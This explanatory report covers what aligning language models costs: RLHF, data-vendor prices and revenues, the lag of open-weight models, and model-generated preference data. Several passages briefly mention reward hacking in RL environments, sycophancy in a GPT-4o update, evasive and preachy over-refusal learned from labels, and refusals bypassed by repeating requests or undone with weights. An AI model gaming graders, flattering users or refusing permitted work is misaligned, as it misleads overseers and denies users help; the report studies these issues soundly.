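# How falling costs of alignment techniques change who can align and deploy near-frontier AI models

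## What alignment techniques do and what their cost consists of

In the first stage of training a large language model, a developer feeds it trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code, and it learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. The result, called a base model, will continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Alignment techniques make a model's behaviour match what its developers or users intend, either through further training or through measures that act while the model runs. Developers call all later training post-training, and most alignment work happens there. The cost of this work affects who can offer the public a usable model and how much care goes into that model's behaviour.

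### From text predictor to assistant

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the change by giving two models the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, much as a list on a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gave only the name and the dates of Bush's two terms. Both models produced the correct name, but post-training changed what the model wrote after it.

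The standard way of producing this change dates from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test and trained the models in three steps.

OpenAI's contractors first wrote the answers a good assistant would give to about 13,000 prompts. In a step called supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to predict those answers the same way it had learned to predict web text.

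OpenAI next had contractors compare answers, because people can usually tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Records of which answer a person preferred are called preference data. OpenAI used them to train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single score.

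The scores come from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the formula predicts that 88% of judges would choose A. Scores of 13 and 11 give the same prediction because only the difference matters. In training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigned to the judge's choice. Here the penalty is 0.13 if the judge chose A and 2.13 if the judge chose B. Reducing the average penalty over many thousands of pairs makes the gap between two answers' scores larger the more judges agree on which is better. Judges often disagree; the contractors who produced InstructGPT's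 training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, OpenAI used another 31,000 prompts, this time without any human labels. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm known as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. A model under this pressure can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. To limit the drift, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from each score:

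score − β · log(probability under the new model / probability under the fine-tuned model).

An answer that is now ten times as likely as it was after the first step therefore loses 2.3β points, and the developer sets β to control how far the model moves. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the source text, the rate of invented facts fell from 41% to 21%. The models produced only about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect, and did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

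The scheme has a weakness that later refinements have not removed. A reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the annotator's own taste into one number, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training. Training then optimizes heavily for that number, which is a proxy for what people want and can differ from what they actually want.

Recipes have grown since 2022. By Lambert's count, InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 demonstrations and 100,000 items of preference data, while Tülu 3 in 2024 used about a million of each. Developers have also added reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. This training needs no reward model. A simulated task with an automatic grader is called an RL environment. The runs can be long. Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, an open reasoning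 model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 graphics processors, or some 150,000 processor-hours, and performance was still rising when the team stopped.

This growth makes the cost of alignment harder to define. According to one view, which Lambert traces to the 2023 paper *LIMA*, a model learns nearly all its knowledge in the prediction stage, and alignment only selects the format in which it answers. If so, turning a base model into an assistant should need fairly little data. Lambert largely agrees that the base model limits what the assistant can do, but leaves open whether long reinforcement learning runs also teach new abilities. In either case, a month of training on mathematics mostly improves capability. Counting all of that training as alignment would overstate the cost of good behaviour, but a budget without it would be too low for an assistant that anyone would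 choose over its competitors.

### The items on the bill

| Item | What it covers | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Requests resembling those of future users | Each release, though old prompts are partly reusable |
| Judgements | Number of judgements × price of each | Each release |
| Generated answers | Computing time to write the answers that judges compare and reward models score | Each release |
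| Training compute | Fine-tuning, reward model, reinforcement learning | Each release |
| Staff and failed experiments | Instructions, quality checks, discarded data and abandoned runs | Each release, less with experience |
| Assurance | Tests and audits that provide evidence of alignment | Each release, and after later changes |
| Running costs | Filters, monitoring, extra computation per answer | Every reply |

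Developers who already have customers have an advantage in obtaining prompts. OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's prompts from people trying out earlier versions of the models. For the first version, it had to ask contractors to write prompts because users seldom typed instructions into GPT-3. A newcomer today has to do the same unless it can copy or generate a suitable set.

The cost of collecting judgements depends as much on how many are needed as on the price of each. OpenAI asked for rankings because they produced comparisons faster than showing two answers at a time. One ranking can yield 36 pairs, but the saving is smaller than that number suggests because the pairs contain much of the same information. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting its examples too closely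 to do well on new ones.

Generating the answers to be compared also costs money. At four to nine answers per prompt, 33,000 prompts require 132,000 to 297,000 answers before any judging begins, and reinforcement learning then needs fresh answers throughout. Training with PPO adds to the computing load because it uses up to four networks at once: the model being trained, a frozen copy for the drift penalty, the reward model, and a network that estimates future reward. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its 175-billion-parameter assistant, both to save compute and because larger reward models had proved unstable in training.

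Skilled labour is the least visible cost. OpenAI's researchers wrote detailed instructions for each task, trained the contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data, delivered in several batches, at about $500,000, and reports that buyers discard much of the first batches while they work out what they want. Suppliers favour buyers with large budgets and well-known names. Buyers also need a working post-training recipe to use the data, so a first-time developer probably pays more for each label that improves a model.

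Most of these are one-off costs, which a developer pays once per release whether ten people use the model or ten million. Running costs grow with use. If F is the one-off cost, N the number of replies the model will ever give and c the running cost of alignment per reply, the average cost per reply is F/N + c. A $500,000 data contract adds five cents to each reply if the model gives ten million replies, and 0.005 cents if it gives ten billion. A hypothetical filter that costs 0.01 cents per reply would cost $1,000 in total over ten million replies and $1 million over ten billion. Cheaper training methods should therefore help small developers most, while the operators of popular services have more to gain from cheaper filters and monitoring.

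When anyone can download a model, the developer pays for training and whoever runs the model pays for each reply. The person running it can also decline to pay for safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that a user who has a copy of the model can trivially switch off any filter that came with it.

Alignment can also reduce a model's performance. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their InstructGPT models worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, and called this an "alignment tax". They removed much of it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. The broader term "safety tax" covers both the extra cost and the lost performance of an aligned model compared with an equally capable unaligned one. This tax can be negative.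 People preferred a small InstructGPT model to a base model over 100 times its size, so a developer who wanted satisfied customers had good reason to pay for that training. But a refusal that loses a customer, or a filter that slows every reply, adds to the tax.

Market prices are a poor guide to the size of the tax. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gives the cost of running a long simulated cyberattack. A run cost about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, and an estimated $46 and $1.19 with two downloadable Chinese models. These prices reflect safeguards, but also model size, profit margin and other factors.

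### How close open-weight models are to the frontier

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A near-frontier, or frontier-adjacent, model is some months behind the strongest models available. The best open-weight models are now near-frontier, so the cost of aligning them matters.

Papers from 2024 and 2025, cited by Casper and colleagues, estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. Most recent estimates for general capability are shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a composite index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the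 gap had grown to 93 days only because 29 days had passed. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Any single figure therefore depends on when in the release cycle the gap is measured.

Averaging over many days avoids this problem. The research group Epoch AI did so for January to May 2026 with its own capability index and found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up once the closed one was no longer significantly better. If the open model must score strictly higher, the lag is six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

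Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by its measure open models had fallen slightly further behind. The drop from "6 to 12" months to "about four" therefore doesn't show that they were steadily catching up. Part of the difference from the older range must come from measuring the gap differently.

Cyber capability is easier to compare over time because AISI tested both older and newer models itself. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months. In July 2026 AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It is unclear whether the gap has kept shrinking. In October 2026 Epoch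 AI, using its own index, placed the next version, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Open-weight models appear to lag closed models by roughly three to six months in general capability and four to seven months in cyber capability. The true gap may be somewhat larger because, according to Epoch AI, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models.

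### An assistant, refusals and assurance

A developer that catches up in capability has not necessarily caught up in behaviour, and "aligned" can describe three different things a developer might pay for. The easiest expense to justify is a pleasant assistant that follows instructions and answers clearly. OpenAI mostly paid for this when it trained InstructGPT. It told the contractors labelling training data to put helpfulness first when a user asked for something harmful, because it had left the harder design decisions for later. The contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

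A developer may also want a model that refuses harmful requests. This requires separate training examples and decisions about what to refuse, and a capable model can still have weak safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but its safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models CAISI used for comparison. However, the model seemed potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak (trick out of its safeguards) than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. Refusals can also be easy to get around. AISI overcame the occasional refusals of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by repeating the request a few times, and it warns that people with access to a model's weights can often reverse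 refusal training easily.

Assurance is evidence that a model is aligned, which is separate from the training meant to align it. Ouyang and colleagues gathered a little of this evidence by hiring a second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, to check whether they also preferred the new models. Outsiders can rarely make such checks on commercial systems. Companies do not publish the data that connects their written rules to a model's behaviour, and Lambert describes that connection as largely unaudited.

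Assurance also goes out of date faster for open-weight models, because a test result applies only to the version tested and anyone can alter a downloaded copy. The developer also cannot take back a faulty release. OpenAI reverted to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025 after an update made the model excessively flattering, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

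Some people argue that cheaper alignment spreads safety, because developers who would otherwise have released a crude or carelessly made model can now afford to make it behave well. Others argue that cheap techniques mainly let less careful developers ship models that are agreeable and look aligned but have weak refusals and little assurance of safety. On this view, the agreeable behavior may even encourage risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer.

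## Paying people to judge and design tasks for models

Both arguments rest on the assumption that alignment has become cheaper, and the cost of human labour is a good way to test it. Developers buy much of this labour from data vendors, outside companies that recruit and manage the people who compare answers, write examples and, increasingly, design tasks for models to practise on. The best known are Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. Some of the vendors' prices and revenues have become public.

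### How a preference-data contract works

A $500,000 contract for preference data is small for this market. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes how such a purchase works and calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of the process.

A buyer first has to find a vendor that will take the job. Vendors favour large and famous buyers because they can organise only so many capable workers at once, and because a well-known customer improves their reputation and may spend more later. A newcomer may have to wait for data it needs quickly. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a team's business, but some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which may help explain why, in 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developer had released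 all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

The buyer and vendor then agree on what workers will record and write long instructions covering priorities and awkward cases. Workers often compare two answers on a five-point scale, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic used an eight-point scale without a tie in its early work, but trained its reward model only on which answer workers preferred, not how strongly. Buyers need to book specialists in mathematics and programming weeks ahead, and can't always move the date if training falls behind schedule.

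The data arrives in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a contract of this size. In the first weeks the buyer reads what the workers produced, finds where the instructions were misleading and asks for changes. If the buyer discards a third of the labels it paid for, each remaining label costs one and a half times the nominal price. By the fourth or fifth week the new data should visibly improve the model. A team doing this for the first time may see no improvement by then, and still have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data they never used in a final model.

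The choice of answers to compare matters as well as the choice of people to compare them. Lambert advises developers to collect preference data on answers from the model they are training or a closely related one, which researchers call on-policy data. Models have different faults, and the reward model needs to penalise those of the model being trained. If that model tends to pad its answers and invent references, for example, comparisons between terse, careful answers from two other models would teach the reward model little about either fault. Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. His evidence includes early versions of Claude, as well as Llama 2, for which Meta collected preference data in 14 stages.

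On-policy data bought for one model loses some of its value when the next model arrives, and a free public dataset built from other companies' models is an imperfect substitute. Demonstrations, the example answers that people write out in full, keep their value longer because developers use them directly on a base model. A buyer of on-policy data must also have its training code, its tests and a running copy of the model ready before the first batch arrives. These demands are hardest for small teams to meet. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data altogether and rely on judgements by models or on reward models that someone else has trained.

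### What the work costs

Vendors seldom publish a price per comparison, but they do advertise wages. The wages in the table come from Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a company profile updated in August 2026. The prices of simulated tasks, or RL environments, come from Barber and Denain's article in Epoch AI's newsletter, which draws on answers from 18 people at environment start-ups, newer AI laboratories and frontier laboratories.

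| Work | Worker's pay | Price to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison by a low-wage crowd worker | about $0.40 (at $5 an hour) | about $0.60 |
| Comparison by a skilled generalist | $2–4 (at $25–50 an hour) | $3–6 |
| One hour of a specialist in engineering, law, medicine or finance | $75–150 | $110–225 |
| One task for an RL environment | unknown | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simulated copy of a website | unknown | about $20,000 |
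| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | unknown | about $300,000 |
| Contract for environments and tasks | unknown | from $300,000 to over $1 million a quarter |

The prices of comparisons and specialists' hours are rough estimates. They assume that a comparison takes five minutes and that the developer pays 1.5 times the worker's wage, which is about the ratio at Mercor. Contrary Research reports that Surge AI charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its rivals, so its customers would pay more than the table suggests.

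A fixed budget buys fewer judgements from experts than from generalists. Kim (2026), in *Mercor*, puts the average pay of the company's experts at $85 an hour in October 2025. At the same ratio of developer cost to worker pay, a developer would pay about $128 an hour. For $500,000, a developer could get more than 100,000 comparisons from skilled generalists or about 3,900 hours of expert time. If lawyers needed an hour to check each long contract analysis, those hours would produce about 3,900 judgements.

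The cheapest labels can be poor. In 2022 Surge AI relabelled a Google dataset in which workers in India had sorted Reddit posts by emotion, and found 30% of the labels severely wrong. For example, the workers had labelled "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. Surge AI sells more expensive labels, so it had an interest in this result, but the example is persuasive because the workers knew English and still missed the sarcasm.

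RL environments are priced differently. An environment might be a working imitation of a spreadsheet program, and a task might be to build a table of revenue by region, which an automatic grader compares with a correct one. One spreadsheet environment can support hundreds of tasks, which share the cost of building it. A $300,000 copy of Slack used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each, while a $20,000 copy of a website used for as many adds about $67. In programming, each environment often holds a single task, because setting up a code repository is fairly cheap.

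Much of a task's price goes toward checking it. A model that fails or passes every attempt learns nothing from the task, because training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. Their greatest worry was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the work, for instance by finding the finished solution in a later version of the code. One founder said ruling this out takes "many many iterations". Managers also have to check that contractors aren't having a language model write the tasks.

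Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals for tasks cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A laboratory trying to stay ahead has reason to pay for exclusivity, but a developer content to be some months behind can save a great deal by buying tasks that others have already bought.

### What workers receive and vendors keep

Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to the contractors who do the work. That figure and the profit margins below come from financial documents that The Information obtained in July 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarizes the story in Chinese. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects 46% in 2027 and 56% by 2030. If margins rise as expected, contractors will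 receive a shrinking share of what developers pay, even if their hourly rates increase.

Surge AI has not disclosed a comparable split. It hires through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, whose website does not mention Surge. It classes its roughly one million workers as contractors, so it avoids payroll taxes, benefits and paid leave, and the workers bear the risk of tasks running out. In 2025 Surge faced a lawsuit accusing it of misclassifying workers, which the plaintiffs' lawyers called "wage theft on a massive scale". Contrary Research notes that a successful challenge could force Surge to treat its workers as employees, and it would then presumably pass some of the extra cost on to developers.

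### How large the market is

Vendors' revenue figures include the workers' pay. The $450 million in annualised revenue that Mercor reported in September 2025 covered everything its customers paid, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Zeff, in *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*, relays the defence that audit firms recommend counting revenue this way and that Surge AI and Scale AI do the same. The gross figure is the useful one for estimating the cost of alignment because it is what developers spend, though the amount the vendor keeps matters more to investors.

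Annualised revenue is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The Information warned against treating it like the revenue of an ordinary business-software company. Customers can leave a data vendor quickly. Meta, for example, suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July.

Mercor has the best-documented recent figures. According to the documents The Information saw, it took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. (茄子 mistakenly presents the 70% as growth over the same period a year earlier.) The 2025 total must have been about $360 million. At a gross margin of 27% to 33%, Mercor would have kept $165 million to $205 million of the half-year's revenue before its other expenses. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models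 behind most AI products. By June, annualised revenue had reached $2 billion. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, as its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

Surge AI reported revenue of $1.2 billion for 2024. Reuters put it at more than $1 billion, a figure SiliconANGLE (2025) repeated in July 2025. The evidence for 2025 revenue is thin. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives $1.4 billion but cites no document or original report. Individual customers account for large parts of these totals. Meta spent $150 million with Surge AI in 2024, 300 times the value of Lambert's contract, and Google's spending has grown to more than $100 million a year.

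Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion for 2025, according to Bloomberg. But in June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts rather than depend on a supplier part-owned by a competitor. Scale AI has since turned towards other businesses and governments, and in July 2026 it appointed a former Google Cloud executive to lead that effort (Dina, 2026, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*). In early December it cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves AI laboratories, according to a Business Insider story relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*.

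Some of Mercor's growth must have come from customers that Scale AI lost, but the newer vendors are now too large for that to be the whole explanation. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, reached annualised revenue of nearly $1 billion in 2026, up from $550 million in January, The Information reported. Another newcomer, micro1, reached $500 million by August. Together with Mercor, they take in about $3.5 billion a year. Surge AI and Scale AI, which dominated the market in 2024, took in about $2.1 billion that year, so total spending would have risen by more than half even if both had since lost every customer. The comparison mixes annualised and annual figures, but the gap is wide enough that even a sizeable error would not change the conclusion that spending rose.

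Published estimates of the market's size are little help. Contrary Research quotes one of $2.6 billion for all data labelling in 2026, which is less than the annualised revenue of Mercor and Handshake alone. Its own calculation gives $35 billion to $70 billion, but depends on a ratio supplied by the head of Turing, which sells training data. None of these figures includes what developers pay their own staff to produce data and environments, and one founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories were doing substantially more of that work in-house.

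A developer's nationality also affects what it can buy, which matters because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Scale AI refuses to sell data to Chinese laboratories and has turned down revenue as a result, according to Fenkell's *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (2026). Mercor, by contrast, plans an office in Asia to win customers that include Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. China has vendors of its own, but the one described in The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* had only $30 million in orders. Chinese developers may buy much less human data than American ones, or they may produce more of it themselves, but one vendor's orders are not enough evidence to tell which.

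### Human data against computing power

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data cost about 3.1 times as much as training compute. They added up estimates of the 2024 revenue of major data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and compared the total with the reported cost of the computing used to train leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

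The two sides of this comparison cover different things. The revenue side includes everything the vendors sold, even to customers that trained none of these models. Scale AI's customers have included General Motors, and Surge AI's include the US Army. The computing side counts only the final training run of each model, leaving out earlier experiments, abandoned runs and the cost of building data centres. Zhu and Kang acknowledge this limit and call their result a comparison of marginal costs, so it should not be read as a breakdown of laboratories' budgets. OpenAI is projected to spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. According to a September 2025 report by The Information, cited by Barber and Denain, Anthropic's leaders discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year. Anthropic is smaller than OpenAI, but Barber and Denain still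 expect it to spend far more on computing than on environments.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. Total spending on labelling can't have grown that much. Scale AI and Surge AI alone took in about $2.1 billion in 2024, so 88-fold growth would mean they took in only about $24 million in 2023, far too little for companies that had been supplying the leading laboratories for years. Zhu and Kang attribute the result largely to Mercor, which was then growing from almost nothing. They may have averaged the vendors' growth rates, which would give a tiny company as much weight as a large one.

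Zhu and Kang's two case studies are more useful. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent about $500,000 on computing for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model and used some 140,000 training examples. Zhu and Kang assume that a human-made example costs $100, so the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. Training SkyRL-SQL, a model that translates questions into database queries, took $360 of computing and 600 examples. At the same assumed price, the data would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. Zhu and Kang note that even if $100 is ten times too high, data would still cost more than computing in both cases. This comparison holds only if people made the examples. MiniMax did not publish what its data cost, and a developer that gets its examples from a program or another model pays much less.

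At the frontier, by contrast, computing costs more than the tasks do, according to estimates from Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments. It estimates that a laboratory uses about $2,400 of computing on each task during reinforcement learning, while the task itself typically costs $200 to $2,000. (Mechanize has a reason to stress this, since high computing costs make expensive tasks look like a sensible purchase.) Computing cost less than $4 per example for MiniMax and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. The split between spending on people and spending on computing therefore depends on how intensively a developer trains on each example. Human-made data could easily be the largest expense for a small developer that trains lightly, so replacing it with something cheaper would change what that developer can afford. A frontier laboratory would save a smaller part of its budget.

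### Whether alignment labour has become cheaper

Nobody publishes a price series for the same comparison by the same kind of worker, so it is hard to say whether that job has become cheaper. There is stronger evidence that developers can do without it. Many new teams skip human preference data, and a model's judgement costs a small fraction of even the lowest human price. Radha Basu, who leads the Indian annotation company iMerit, describes the same change in *iMerit’s Radha Basu on how AI is reshaping India’s data annotation jobs* (Ananthu, 2026), saying that the work is moving from routine labelling towards specialised expertise. Her company sells that expertise, but the wages vendors advertise and the types of work they now offer support her account.

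Developers are spending more on human data even though simple judgements have become cheaper, because they have changed what they buy. Suppose a laboratory once paid $500,000 for 100,000 comparisons at $5 each. It now has a model make those comparisons for very little, and spends $2 million on 2,000 tasks at $1,000 each, so its human-data budget has quadrupled.

A task can also replace a large amount of repeated human judgement, so even an expensive task can provide cheap feedback, at least where a program can recognise success. A person who compares two answers produces one record, and the developer needs more records for the next model. A task's automatic grader can score any number of attempts, by this model and its successors, until the task becomes too easy. One person interviewed by Barber and Denain suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. If a task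 costs $1,000 and its grader scores 10,000 attempts before then, the human work costs ten cents per score.

Little of this new work looks like alignment in the ordinary sense. Barber and Denain found that programming and office software account for most of the demand for environments, and that demand for mathematics environments may be falling. People in the industry generally treat these environments as separate from RLHF and from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against written principles. Mercor's tests of AI models cover investment banking, consulting, law and medicine, and Foody describes the laboratories' aim as "models that do economically valuable work". Most of the recent growth in spending has therefore probably gone towards making models more capable. No vendor or laboratory has published a breakdown that would give the exact share.

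The boundary between capability and alignment work is also blurred in places. Mercor and Surge AI both sell red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the faults they find. A doctor who rewards a model for admitting uncertainty about a diagnosis makes it both better at medicine and more honest. Making graders hard to fool also matters for alignment, since a model that earns rewards by cheating in training may learn to cheat elsewhere. A developer that buys cheap, badly checked environments could end up with a model that is both less capable and less trustworthy.

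The rise in vendors' revenue is therefore weak evidence that alignment itself has become more expensive. A developer that wants a polite assistant with ordinary refusals no longer has to hire many people to compare its answers. It still needs people for judgements that require expertise, and it competes for the same lawyers, doctors and engineers as laboratories with far larger budgets. Foody argues that a business starting from a good open model can train it further "with a fraction of the resources required at the frontier". Mercor hopes to sell such businesses the data, and according to 茄子 it expects that by 2028 start-ups and large companies outside the AI industry will bring it more revenue than the makers of foundation models.

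## Replacing human judgements with judgements by models

A developer that cannot outbid the leading laboratories for human annotators can have a language model compare answers instead. The developer trains on these comparisons, called synthetic preference data, just as it would on human preferences, but it must decide what the judging model should reward and find out where its judgements are wrong.

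### How a model produces preference data

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a public dataset that shows most of the steps. They began with 63,967 prompts from six existing collections, including questions built on false premises. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models, and had each write an answer. They deliberately included several sizes of the same model family so that the same style would appear in both good and bad answers. If only strong models wrote in a polished style, a reward model trained on the scores could learn to reward polish.

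The next step was a written standard, which serves the same purpose as the instructions that a buyer of human data writes for contractors. It described what each score from 1 to 5 meant for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 read all four answers to a prompt together, scored each one on these criteria and gave its reasons. Each answer's overall score is the average of its four scores, and any two answers to a prompt with different overall scores form a preference pair.

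Other developers show the judging model two answers and ask which is better. They can record the probability it assigns to each answer, which carries more information than its choice alone. Models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked twice with the order swapped and averaged the two probabilities. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the recorded preference for A is 0.65.

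The last step is to filter out bad pairs, and careless filtering can do harm. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets, some labelled by humans and some by models. They trained Llama 3 8B on the original and cleaned versions and had another reward model score its answers. The most reliable method removed a pair when more than half of a committee of six public reward models disagreed with its label. On a safety dataset, this raised the average score from 6.3 to 8.5. Reversing the labels of the same pairs, instead of removing them, cut the score to 3.2. Using GPT-4o alone to decide which pairs to remove lowered the score on one of the four datasets from 6.5 to 5.7. Since a reward model also did the final scoring, some of the committee's success may only reflect agreement among similar models.

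### The first experiments

Anthropic introduced the use of model judgements in alignment in 2022 because training on human labels had produced an assistant that dodged difficult questions. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the model learned to give them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgements, guided by 16 short written principles.

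Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. When asked how to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, it recommended an app. They then had the model criticise its own answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, and repeated this up to four times. The rewritten Wi-Fi answer was that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They fine-tuned a base model on these revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

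In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one, again using a randomly chosen principle. Bai and colleagues combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and used it for reinforcement learning. The method therefore removed human labels only for harmlessness, and it still relied on people for 42,496 of the hostile prompts.

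Crowdworkers judged the result less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison was somewhat biased towards the new method, because Anthropic had collected the older human labels under instructions that encouraged evasiveness, but told the crowdworkers doing the final evaluation to prefer answers that engaged with the question. With too much training, the new model became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to many replies. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting some of the principles. With human labels, a similar change could have required new instructions and another round of data collection, so a model judge also makes it cheaper for a developer to revise the behaviour it trains for.

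Lee and colleagues at Google ran the first direct comparison of human and model labels. They used Bai and colleagues' term for training on a model's labels, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained a small model, PaLM 2 XS, once with a reward model based on human preferences and once with a reward model based on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L. Human evaluators then compared each version with the model before reinforcement learning.

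| Task and measure | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The starting model's replies were harmless 64% of the time. On summaries and helpful dialogue, the differences between human and model labels were not statistically significant. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and correcting for length reduced their win rates over it by almost the same amount, to about 60%. The cheap model labels worked as well as the expensive human labels on these fairly simple tasks.

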